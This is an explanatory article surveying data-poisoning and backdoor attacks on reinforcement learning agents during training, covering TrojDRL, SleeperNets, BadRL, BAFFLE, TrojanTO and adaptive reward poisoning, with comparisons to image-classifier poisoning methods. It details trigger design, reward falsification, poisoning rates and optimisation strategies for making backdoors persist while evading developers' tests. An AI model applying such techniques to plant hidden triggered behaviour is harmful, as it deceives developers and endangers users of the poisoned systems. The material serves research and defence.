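# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning agents while they are being trained

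## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a score after each one. The training software then adjusts the agent so that it collects higher total scores. Developers use the method for game-playing programs, robots, self-driving cars and share trading, and to fine-tune language models. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the states, actions or scores from which the agent learns, so that it learns something its developer, the victim of the attack, did not intend. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present in the input.

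Suppose a developer trains an agent to play the Atari game Breakout over 80 million time steps. After every batch of 160 steps, the software slightly changes the agent's parameters, and the updated agent plays the next batch. An attacker can tamper with one step in 4,000 by pasting a small grey square into the corner of the screen image and changing the score the agent receives. Boing Boing's *Tiny alterations in training data can introduce "backdoors" into machine learning models* (2019) quotes Wenchao Li, one of the researchers behind an early attack of this kind, explaining the idea in its simplest form. If the score jumps whenever the patch is on screen and the character moves right, the agent learns to move right whenever the patch appears. The agent keeps changing, which makes the attack harder. It goes through 25 updates between one tampered step and the next, and nearly half a million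 by the end of training.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned 20,000 of 80 million steps. The training software they used has a published setting of 160 steps per update.

### The training loop

At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and gets a reward rₜ. OpenAI's introductory page *Part 1* distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, the possibly partial view of it that the agent receives. Papers on backdoors mostly write "state" for both, but the difference matters because a patch pasted into a screen image changes the observation and not the state of the game.

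The agent's goal is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network with parameters θ. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. All three quantities depend on the policy, so they change when it changes.

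Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017), in *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical loop, the one that Kiourti and colleagues later attacked. The current policy plays 32 copies of a game at once for five steps each, and the software records every state, action and reward. It then estimates returns by working backwards. It starts from a second network's guess at the value of the last state and adds in the rewards one by one, Rₜ = rₜ + γRₜ₊₁. Next it updates the policy, moves the value network's guesses towards the returns it has just computed, and begins again with the new policy. The policy-gradient update, with learning rate α, is

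θ ← θ + α [Rₜ − V(sₜ)] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The bracketed term estimates the advantage. The update makes the recorded action more probable in that state when the term is positive and less probable when it is negative.

Q-learning takes another route. It learns Q-values and lets the agent pick whichever action has the highest one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward just received. When a neural network computes the Q-values, the software adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the square of that difference. The new estimate, called the target, also depends on the network, so it changes as the network learns. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, explains that the usual remedy is to compute targets from an older copy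 of the network and update that copy only occasionally.

Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a dataset assembled beforehand, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. Its policy decides which states it reaches, and those states shape the next policy. Clemente and colleagues warn that this feedback loop can make training diverge. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), dampened the loop with a replay memory, now usually called a replay buffer, which stores the last N steps. Each update uses a random sample of these steps, so the agent learns from the behaviour of many past policies at once.

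Clemente and colleagues' loop uses a poisoned step in one update and then discards it. A replay buffer can keep the step for a long time and sample it repeatedly, so later versions of the network can also be trained on it.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack targets a policy after training, when it is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change. The attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes the policy choose a bad action. A frozen policy gives the same action probabilities for the same input every time, so an attacker with access to it can try one change after another and keep what works. Surveys such as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classify these as test-time attacks, separate from training-time attacks.

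Training-time attacks target a policy that is still being updated. MPI-SWS's tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) identifies the places where an attacker can interfere: the state sent to the agent, the action sent to the environment, and the reward returned to the agent. An attacker can poison an image classifier by mislabeling some of its training images. The same method works on an agent that learns by copying recorded actions, but most reinforcement learning agents have no labels to falsify, so the attacker has to make the wrong action more rewarding.

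Some attackers want to change the whole policy. The crude method is to flip the sign of every reward, which teaches the agent to do as badly as possible. A more exact method, which the tutorial works through, can teach the agent any policy the attacker chooses. The attacker picks rewards that give the chosen policy's action a Q-value of ε > 0 in every state and all other actions a Q-value of 0. The best action in the next state then always has value ε, so subtracting the discounted value γε gives a false reward of ε − γε for the attacker's action and −γε for any other. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, these rewards are 0.01 and −0.99. A learner that finds the optimal policy for these rewards will settle on the attacker's policy, provided that the attacker can make rewards as large as necessary and make them depend on the action. If that policy performs badly, though, the developer will notice at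 the first test.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the agent to act normally in ordinary states and take a chosen target action in states that contain a trigger. The developer's tests contain no trigger, so the agent passes them. Most work on poisoning agents with triggers has this aim. It is harder than ruining the whole policy, because the attacker has to preserve the agent's ordinary skill while changing what it does in triggered states.

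### Inside the episode or after it

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), a paper on a later backdoor attack of the same name, divides attackers by when they must decide what to poison. An inner-loop attacker sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, this attacker receives the state, decides whether to add the trigger, waits for the agent's action and then sets the reward, without knowing what will happen later in the episode. An outer-loop attacker lets the agent finish the episode, reads the whole record, picks the steps to poison and rewrites them before the agent learns from them, either in the replay buffer or in the batch for the next update. The outer-loop attacker therefore knows what followed each action, but adds the trigger only after the agent has acted on the clean state.

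Rathbun and colleagues (2024) held that inner-loop and outer-loop attacks require the same level of access to the training process. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) say instead that outer-loop attacks often need malware that can read and write the memory of the victim's machine, whereas anyone who publishes a simulator is already in the inner loop of everyone who trains on it. The later view looks right for simulators, but many of them return only states. In those cases, the victim's own code computes the reward, and the attacker can neither see nor change it.

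### What counts as a successful backdoor

Both papers write the attacker's aims in nearly the same form. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the policy that comes out of poisoned training and π the one that would have come out of clean training. The attacker wants to

maximise E[π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))]

minimise E[ |V of π⁺ at s − V of π at s| ]

where E is the average over ordinary states s, and both values refer to the original task with no tampering. The top line asks for the target action under the trigger. The bottom line asks for normal performance without it.

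Nearly every experiment on backdoors reports three measures that follow from this. Attack success rate is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action. To compute it, Rathbun and colleagues record an ordinary episode, add the trigger to every state in it and calculate the probability of the target action. Where actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, requiring an exact match is impractical, so the 2026 paper counts a success when every component lies within 0.2 of the target. Benign return is the total reward that the agent earns with no trigger present. Authors often give it as a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earns, and the 2024 paper caps that percentage at 100. Poisoning rate is the share of training steps that the attacker alters.

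Attack success rate records which action the agent chose, but not how much damage that action did. An agent that brakes for a single frame when it sees the trigger scores as well as one that brakes dangerously in traffic. Kiourti and colleagues had instead defined the attacker's goal as reducing the agent's total reward when the trigger is present. They also required that an unpoisoned agent play about equally well with and without the trigger, a condition that later papers tend to omit. Without that check, an experimenter might attribute to the backdoor a weakness that unpoisoned agents also have.

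### TrojDRL

The trigger in *TrojDRL* was a grey 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. The triggered state is (1 − m)·s + m·Δ, where s is the original state, the mask m is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and Δ contains the grey pixel values. Clemente and colleagues' software shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels, so at that size the patch covers 9 of 7,056 pixels.

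Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The strong attacker, such as a cloud company that runs the training, can change states, actions and rewards. The weak attacker, who has tampered with the game environment, can change only states and rewards. In triggered states, the agent received a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, the two ends of the normal range. Later authors call this static reward poisoning. The strong attacker also replaced the agent's action, using the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half. The weak attacker let the agent choose its own action and then set the reward accordingly.

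The attacker needs the punishments because training updates the policy according to the advantage, which is the return minus the value of the state. If every triggered state brought +1, the value network would soon predict it, the advantage would shrink towards zero, and the policy would have no reason to favour one action. With half the triggered states at +1 and half at −1, the immediate rewards average zero, so the target action earns one point more than the average and the other actions earn one point less. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues tested this on Breakout in the conference version of *TrojDRL* (2020), and the attack failed when they left out the −1.

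An untargeted attack uses the same effect. In every triggered state, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and always sets the reward to +1. Every action then looks equally good, so the agent learns to act more or less at random when it sees the patch. This attack needed more poisoned steps, between 80,000 and 320,000 depending on the game.

The targeted attack worked very well on the Atari games used to test it, six in the 2019 preprint and five in the conference version. With 0.025% of training steps poisoned, the agents took the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states and played normally otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many triggered states in a row it took before the agent lost a life. In Breakout, a normal agent lasted 822 states on average. An agent backdoored by the strong attacker, who could force the agent's actions, lasted 24, and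 one backdoored by the weak attacker, who could not, lasted 27. Both are roughly the time the ball takes to return to the paddle. Forcing actions therefore gained the attacker almost nothing in Breakout, which is a concern for anyone who trains on their own machine but in somebody else's environment. It made more difference in Space Invaders, where agents lasted 75 states with forcing and 140 without, compared with 221 for a normal agent. The results were less clear in Crazy Climber, where the corresponding figures were 423, 483 and 664, with very wide spreads. But the triggered agents in that game scored no points before they failed, while the normal agent gained 13,870, so the backdoor stopped them from playing effectively even when they did not lose a life quickly.

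Later tests have produced less favourable results than these. In 2024 Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version against agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on six tasks. In 2026 Rathbun and colleagues tried *TrojDRL* on four Atari games and on standard simulated robots with continuous actions. Its success rates on Atari ranged from 88.2% to 98.6%, although the poisoned Pacman agent earned about a third less reward than a clean one. Its results on the simulated robots were inconsistent.

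| Task | Year of test | Attack success rate | Benign return against an unpoisoned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2024 | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 2024 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 2024 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety Car (simulated driving) | 2024 | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 2024 | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Highway Merge | 2024 | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 2026 | 65.5% | −15.8 points against −5.4 |
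| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2026 | 25.6% | 47% |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 2026 | 20.3% | 35% |

Researchers presenting rival attacks ran these tests, so the results call for some caution. In 2024 they did treat each attack fairly by trying two reward sizes and reporting the better result. The robot figures deserve less weight because *TrojDRL* was designed for a small set of discrete actions, and the testers had to devise the continuous version themselves. Kiourti and colleagues thought backdoors would probably carry over to continuous control, but on this evidence their own method needs more work to do so. Physical robots have also been difficult to attack. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that existing backdoor attacks had limited effect on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacks tested included BadRL, which poisons training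 only at the moments when it does the most damage.

On Breakout, the attack's success depended on when the training data was poisoned. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 steps in four ways. The backdoor took hold when the steps were spread evenly over training, but not when they were concentrated at the beginning, middle or end. Raising the number to a million did not help either, because the agent then failed to learn the game. Part of the reason may be the number of updates affected. Each update uses 160 steps, so 20,000 consecutive steps fill only 125 of the half a million updates, while the same number spread evenly can affect 20,000. But they tested timing on only one game, and a policy that has just begun to learn also differs from a nearly finished one in other ways, such as how often it still tries the target action on its own.

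*TrojDRL* used an attack schedule fixed before training, regardless of what the agent had learned. It left for future work an attack that monitors the agent and chooses when to interfere accordingly, and warned that this monitoring could add a lot of computation.

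## Why an attack tuned on a frozen policy can fail on a learning one

Kiourti and colleagues picked their grey square by hand. An attacker might hope to do better by having a computer search for the pattern that most strongly brings out the target action. The search needs a score for each candidate, and an obvious one comes from image classification. It treats the policy as a classifier whose classes are the actions, and it gives a trigger the loss

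L(δ) = E[ −log π(a⁺ | δ(s); θ) ]

where δ(s) is again the triggered state, a⁺ the target action and θ the policy's parameters. This is the cross-entropy trigger loss. A policy that takes the target action with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one that takes it with probability 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. To lower the loss, the attacker runs triggered states through the network, calculates how the loss would respond to each pixel or sensor value in the trigger, shifts those values slightly, and repeats.

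The search changes only the trigger and keeps the policy's parameters fixed, so it is an evasion attack, even if the attacker later uses the trigger for poisoning. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) object to the loss because it "assumes a static policy model", typically one that has finished learning, while the policy under attack changes with every update. A version of their attack that used this loss did less damage than their main version in all four Atari games they tested.

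Whoever activates the backdoor later needs one pattern that the final policy responds to. Recomputing the loss after every update would keep θ current but would not provide that pattern, because each new trigger would be tuned to the policy at that update, and the steps poisoned earlier would have taught the agent about older triggers.

### The problem in two levels

A poisoner needs a trigger that works on the policy that comes out of training, and the poison helps to shape that policy. Let P stand for everything the attacker puts into the data: the trigger, the choice of steps, and any false actions and rewards. The problem is then to

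choose P to minimise E[ −log π(a⁺ | δ(s); θ(P)) ]

where θ(P) = the parameters that result from training on data that contain P

Finding the best poison is a bilevel optimisation problem because it contains a second optimisation problem, the victim's own training. In Cui and colleagues' version, the attacker minimises the trained agent's return under attack, subject to a cap on the poisoning rate and no loss of benign return.

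The derivative shows how the two problems differ. When the attacker changes the trigger slightly, the final loss changes by

dL/dδ = ∂L/∂δ + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ/dδ)

The term ∂L/∂δ is the direct effect of the pattern, which changes the action when the network stays the same. The product after it is the effect through training, where changing the pattern in the data changes the network's parameters, which in turn change the action. A search on a frozen policy includes only the direct effect. But a backdoor is by definition learned, so the effect through training ought to account for most of the attack's effect.

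Calculating exactly how poisoned data changes the policy during training takes a lot of computation, so attackers have a good reason to leave it out. They would have to differentiate through every update, and the Breakout run that Kiourti and colleagues attacked had half a million of them. In reinforcement learning, they would also have to work out how each update changes the agent's next batch of experience, which depends on a game or simulator that usually has no derivative.

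The most obvious problem with tuning a trigger on a frozen policy is that ordinary training will later change the weights the trigger exploits. These changes happen for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

A trigger that already works changes the network very little during training. When the agent takes an action of probability p and receives a reward for it, the update is proportional to 1 − p, so at p = 0.99 it is close to zero. The search therefore favours triggers for which a rewarded step changes the network least, and the attack continues to depend on how the current weights happen to respond to the trigger.

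The changed policy also visits different states. A beginner at Breakout loses the ball within seconds and sees a nearly full wall of bricks, while a skilled player spends much of the game facing a wall with many bricks missing. A trigger tuned on the beginner's screens may not work on the skilled player's.

### A toy example

The following calculation is an illustration and does not model any published attack. Suppose a policy has two actions and two weights, and takes the target action with probability σ(θ·x), where x is the input and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The weights start at θ = (2, 0). The clean input is (−1, 0), so the agent takes the target action with probability σ(−2), or 0.12.

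The attacker may add a trigger of length 2. On the frozen policy, the best choice is (2, 0), which points along the weights. It changes the input to (1, 0) and raises the probability to 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. The trigger (0, 2) has no effect on the frozen policy. It changes the input to (−1, 2), but the weight on the second coordinate is zero, so the probability stays at 0.12 and the loss at 2.13.

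Now let the agent take the target action once on the triggered input and receive a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + (1 − p) x

For the trigger (2, 0), the factor 1 − p is only 0.12, and the weights move from (2, 0) to about (2.12, 0). For the trigger (0, 2), the factor is 0.88, and the weights move to about (1.12, 1.76). This raises the probability of the target action from 0.12 to 0.92, so after one update the apparently useless trigger works better than (2, 0).

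If training on clean data then continues and subtracts 3.12 from the first weight, the weights become (−1.00, 0) in one case and (−2.00, 1.76) in the other. The table gives the probability of the target action at each stage.

| Stage | Input with trigger (2, 0) | Input with trigger (0, 2) | Clean input, agent poisoned with (2, 0) | Clean input, agent poisoned with (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
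| After one rewarded update | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| After further clean training | 0.27 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Same clean training, no poison at all | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The trigger (2, 0) depended on a weight that the ordinary task also uses, so it failed when the task changed that weight. Another poisoned step would push the weight back up, from −1.00 to −0.27, and undo part of what the agent had just learned about the ordinary task. The trigger (0, 2) uses a weight that clean data never change, because clean inputs always have a zero in the second position and each update is proportional to the input.

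This is the toy model's most generous assumption. A patch in a corner of the screen where nothing ever happens nearly satisfies it in a network's first layer, but the deeper layers process the patch and the game with the same weights. Cui and colleagues warn that clean training can remove a network's response to a hand-made trigger unless the attacker keeps poisoning.

The direction of the clean training matters just as much. If it had added 3.12 to the first weight instead, (2, 0) would have ended at 0.99 and (0, 2) at 0.33. A trigger tuned on a frozen policy can survive if training happens to strengthen the weights it exploits, but the attacker has no control over whether that happens.

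The poisoned update with (0, 2) also doubled the probability of the target action on the clean input, from 0.12 to 0.25, because the triggered input still contains the clean one. This side effect would put a real attacker at risk of discovery. By the end, clean training has made the target action the usual choice on the clean input, so the figure of 0.996 overstates the backdoor's effect. An agent trained without the poison would reach 0.75 on the same triggered input. A fairer measure is how much the poisoned update added to θ·x, the number that goes into σ. It added 0.12 for the trigger (2, 0) and 4.40 for (0, 2), and later weight changes don't alter those contributions.

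Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent took the target action on the poisoned step. At a probability of 0.12, it would do so about one time in eight. An attacker who can override the agent's actions can force the target action, but any other attacker has to wait for the agent to choose it. If the agent chooses its own actions and the attacker gives +1 for the target action and −1 for the other, the average update is 2p(1 − p)x. The factor 2p(1 − p) is 0.21 for both triggers, and one average update would raise the probability of the target action under (0, 2) only from 0.12 to 0.28. The agent therefore also learns slowly from a trigger that almost never produces the target action, because it seldom takes the action that the attacker wants to reward.

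### How poisoners of image classifiers met the same problem

Researchers who poison image classifiers ran into this between 2018 and 2021, and their experiments show it more cleanly than most work on agents. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular photograph. They could add correctly labelled images to the training set, but they could not alter the photograph itself. Their method, feature collision, uses the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from an image. It looks for a poison image x that minimises

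‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features, t is the target photograph, b is a harmless image from another class, and β controls how closely the poison must resemble b. A person sees a picture of a frog and labels it a frog. The network computes nearly the same features for it as for the target, which might be an aeroplane. When the victim trains on the poison, the classifier moves its boundary to put the poison among the frogs, and the aeroplane goes with it.

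The method assumes that f does not change. Shafahi and colleagues first tested it on a dog-versus-fish classifier that used frozen features from a pretrained network and trained only the final layer. One poisoned image among about 1,800 training images was enough for each of 1,099 targets. They point out that this task was unusually easy to poison because the final layer had more weights than there were training images.

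Shafahi and colleagues then let all the layers train, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and a single poison failed. The attack had solved its optimisation problem, but the poison matched the target only because of imperfections in the early layers. Training corrected those imperfections, and the poison's features moved back among those of its own class. To reach a success rate of about 60%, they needed 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended into it.

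Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and approximated the victim's training by simulating two steps of it:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇L_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇L_train(θ₁)

Here L_train is the ordinary training loss on data that include the poison. They then adjusted the poison so that the model at θ₂ was more likely to misclassify the target. Because the poison affects both steps, this method captures part of the effect that a search against a frozen model leaves out.

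Simulating training was not enough on its own. Poisons made on one practice network were fitted to its weights at a particular stage of training, and they failed on a network with a different random start. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 practice networks, each at a different stage, and restarted each one when it finished training. The poison then had to work on networks both early and late in training. Using many networks mattered more than restarting them, because success only fell from 60% to 51% without restarts, whereas poisons made on a single network were ineffective.

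The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, using 25 poisoned images among 50,000. When the victim trained from scratch, poisoning 1% of the images succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same from-scratch test on dogs and birds.

Their measurements suggest that a trigger shouldn't be judged by its immediate effect alone. During the search, the average practice network still classified the target correctly two steps after training on the poison, so by that measure the attack never worked. But the poison's small effects accumulated over the victim's full training run, about 80,000 updates at their settings. The immediate measure also stopped improving after about 25 rounds of the search, while the poisons' success on real victims kept rising up to 200 rounds. An attacker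 who chose poisons by their immediate effect would have stopped too early or given up.

### Matching the update instead of the output

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approach, and it complicates any simple rule against frozen models. They tuned their poisons on one network with its parameters held fixed. What they tuned was the direction in which the poisons would push the parameters. Let g_adv be the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, and let g_poison be the total gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attack minimises

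1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The victim then trains on innocent-looking images, and each step also teaches the wrong label for an image that the victim never sees.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack works if the victim's gradient keeps pointing partly in the attacker's direction and the training steps are small enough. They enforce this alignment at only one set of parameters, so the proof does not cover the rest of training, where they measured the alignment instead. It stayed positive throughout training on a poisoned set, whereas training on a clean set came to push against the wrong label. Some of the alignment carries over to other parameters because a poison that looks more like the target will produce a gradient similar to the target's in almost any network.

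One comparison tested the attacks on an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%. On a six-layer network, with larger changes to the images allowed, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time and gradient matching 86.25%. Changes in features during training seem to weaken feature collision less when the network has fewer layers.

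On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on one of their graphics processors, while their own attack needed less than four hours. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, their attack succeeded 80% of the time. But in a stricter benchmark on CIFAR-10, poisons made on one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type and 8% against another. Including the other type among the networks used to make the poisons raised the 8% to 35%.

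All these attacks targeted single photographs. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor, which makes a classifier mislabel any image of a chosen class that has a coloured patch on it. Their basic version also kept one set of parameters fixed. They noticed that such poisons may overfit a network that has seen only clean data, whereas the victim's network will train on the poison. So they periodically retrained the practice network on the poisoned data and continued optimising the poison with the new parameters. The retraining often raised the success rate by more than 20%.

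With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch worked in 85% of cases on the 18-layer network and in 73% to 75% on two other types of network. With 0.1% poisoned, it worked in only 25%, so the attack still needed a fair amount of poisoned data even though it anticipated training.

Souri and colleagues fixed the patch in advance and tuned only the training images, whereas someone attacking an agent can usually choose the trigger and paste it openly into the data. The same lesson still applies. An attacker can use a frozen network to predict how poisoned data will change the network, and can improve the prediction by updating the frozen network from time to time. It is a mistake to use the frozen network only to measure current behavior.

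### Moving parameters without moving data

Unlike an image classifier, an agent that learns by acting in its environment changes its training data as its parameters change. In offline reinforcement learning, the parameter changes can be studied separately, because the agent learns from a fixed set of experience collected earlier by other policies and never acts in the environment during training.

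Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, poisoned such datasets without access to the victim's training or knowledge of its algorithm. They first trained their own agent on the data to earn as little reward as possible. Then, in a random 10% of the recorded steps, they added a trigger to the state, replaced the action with the one this agent would choose, and set the reward higher than three quarters of those in the dataset.

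The triggers were chosen without tuning them on any policy. For three simulated robots, the trigger was three velocity readings, each set to its median value in the data. For a driving task, it was a small white patch in the corner of the image.

They tested nine learning algorithms on the four tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents did 3.4% worse than clean ones on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive time steps, average returns fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. These percentages use a scale on which zero is the return of the deliberately bad agent. The drop also varied widely among algorithms. On the hopping robot, returns fell by 86% for an agent that copies recorded actions and by 48% for one that makes deliberately cautious value estimates.

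A simple, hand-set trigger therefore still works while the learner's parameters change, as long as the data keep presenting it. A learner that goes over a fixed dataset many times meets the same poisoned steps on each pass, whatever its parameters are by then. But Gong and colleagues' attack used a poisoning rate 400 times that of *TrojDRL*. The backdoor also persisted when they continued training the agents on clean data, with returns under the trigger improving by 8.1% in one task and by less than 4% in the others. This resembles the toy example, in which clean data never change one of the weights, although they did not test whether that is the reason.

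*TrojanTO* (2025) presents an attack on models such as the Decision Transformer, which predict the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return that the user wants. Because these models learn by imitating recorded actions, falsifying rewards made almost no difference to the backdoor, so the attack falsifies the action directly. The attacker takes a pretrained model, trains a backdoor into it and publishes the result.

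*TrojanTO* sets out the attack in two linked parts:

trigger: choose δ to minimise the backdoor loss, given the model

model: choose θ to minimise a weighted sum of the backdoor loss and the ordinary loss, given the trigger

The attacker alternates between updating the trigger and updating the model, taking several steps on each. Halfway through, the attacker fixes the trigger and updates only the model, which gives the model time to learn the final pattern. This is simpler than MetaPoison's simulated training because each update uses the current version of the other part, without predicting how that part will change in response.

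One experiment changed the order, so that the attacker tuned the trigger first, for the same number of steps, and trained the model afterwards. Averaged over three types of model, six tasks and three target actions, attack success fell from 72% to 51%, while normal performance stayed at 91% of a clean model's. The recorded data were the same in both cases, so the loss of 21 percentage points came from tuning the trigger on a model that had not yet begun to learn the backdoor.

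The loss is substantial but not total, since half the attacks still worked with a trigger tuned on the old model. Tuned triggers also don't always beat handmade ones. In a preliminary test with one target action, a tuned trigger succeeded 56% of the time on a running robot, where a handmade one never worked. On a walking robot, the handmade trigger succeeded 62% of the time and the tuned one 37%. Which sensor readings the trigger altered could matter more than the values it set them to. On the running robot, altering one set of three readings gave 92% success, while altering another gave zero.

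*TrojanTO* also reports that BAFFLE scored only 37% on the same models, with 10% of the data poisoned compared with 0.3% for *TrojanTO*. The comparison favors *TrojanTO* because its attacker runs the training, while BAFFLE's can only edit a dataset. BAFFLE also relies on false rewards, which hardly affect these models, and aims for low returns rather than a particular action.

### When the data move as well

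Cui and colleagues point out that in online learning, unlike learning from a fixed dataset, poisoning one step can change the distribution of all the data the agent learns from later. Gong and colleagues trained an agent to perform badly by minimising its return, which worked on recorded data covering many situations. They argue that the same training would fail online, because a robot rewarded for doing badly would learn to fall over immediately and never learn how to fail in other situations.

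A poisoned agent can get stuck in a similar way. *TooBadRL* (2025) tunes its trigger before the poisoning begins. When it attacked a simulated hopping robot from the start of training, attack success rose quickly, but the robot's normal performance stayed near zero for the whole run. One plausible explanation is that a robot disturbed before it can hop never reaches the states in which it would learn to. The agent learned to respond to the trigger, but it was not competent enough to hide the backdoor.

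This makes the attacker's two-level problem much harder than it is for images. A practice network trained on the victim's dataset gets the same images as the victim, but a practice agent may reach different parts of the game, and a small difference early on can send the two agents to different states for the rest of training. An attacker with access to the real training run can avoid some of this guesswork by observing the learner as it changes, for example by reading its Q-values before deciding what to alter.

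## Steering a learner by watching its value estimates

An attacker who can read an agent's Q-values during training can calculate how the next false reward will change them. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this helps an attacker who uses no trigger and wants to change the agent's ordinary behaviour. Against a simple learner, choosing false rewards this way can cut the attack time from exponential in the number of states to polynomial, but only if the attacker can make large changes to the reward.

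The victim in their analysis stores a Q-value for every state-action pair in a table. It normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. At each step the attacker sees the state, action, next state, true reward and whole Q-table, then adds an amount δₜ between −Δ and Δ to the reward. The agent then makes the ordinary Q-learning update, with learning rate α, using the falsified reward rₜ + δₜ.

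The attacker has a target policy, which may specify actions in only a few states, called target states. The agent agrees with it when, in every target state, an action the attacker wants has the highest Q-value. The attacker's problem is to

minimise E[ number of steps t at which Qₜ disagrees with the target policy ]

Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if this number is finite, meaning the agent eventually adopts the target policy and keeps it. The measure does not account for how much reward the attacker has to falsify.

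Choosing δₜ is a control problem, much like the agent's own. The attacker's state is (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, rₜ, Qₜ). Because this includes the learner's value estimates, Qₜ, the learner's update rule helps determine the attacker's next state. An adaptive attack (closed-loop control in MPI-SWS's tutorial) uses Qₜ, while a non-adaptive attack (open-loop control) uses only the transition and always makes the same change for the same state and action.

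The running example is a row of five states with the goal at the right end. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's total reward, and reaching the goal adds 1 and ends the episode. The agent starts next to the goal, and its best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants it to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

### How small a change is harmless

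False rewards of at most Δ per step can shift a Q-value, in the long run, by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). To make the agent prefer its second-best action, the attacker can lower the best one by that amount and raise the other by the same, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If g is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent therefore ends up with the correct policy whenever

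Δ < Δ₁ = (1 − γ) g / 2

With γ = 0.9 and g = 1, the safe bound is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. With γ = 0.99 it falls to 0.005, because false rewards further in the future count for more. Wider gaps raise the bound, so widening them is a possible defence.

Two more thresholds depend on what the attacker wants. Let G be the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse in a target state. Then

Δ₂ = (1 − γ) G / 2

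Δ₃ = (1 + γ) G / 2

Below Δ₂, no attack can impose the target policy permanently, although the agent may not settle on the correct policy either. Above Δ₃, even a non-adaptive attack succeeds. The theory does not determine what happens between Δ₂ and Δ₃, which is 19 times Δ₂ at γ = 0.9.

On the chain, an agent in the leftmost state needs four moves to reach the goal, for a return of 0.3851. If it walks into the wall once before setting off, its return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3851 = 0.2466. The gap is 0.1385, which gives Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132, the values Zhang and colleagues report. This gap is the smallest on the chain, so Δ₁ equals Δ₂.

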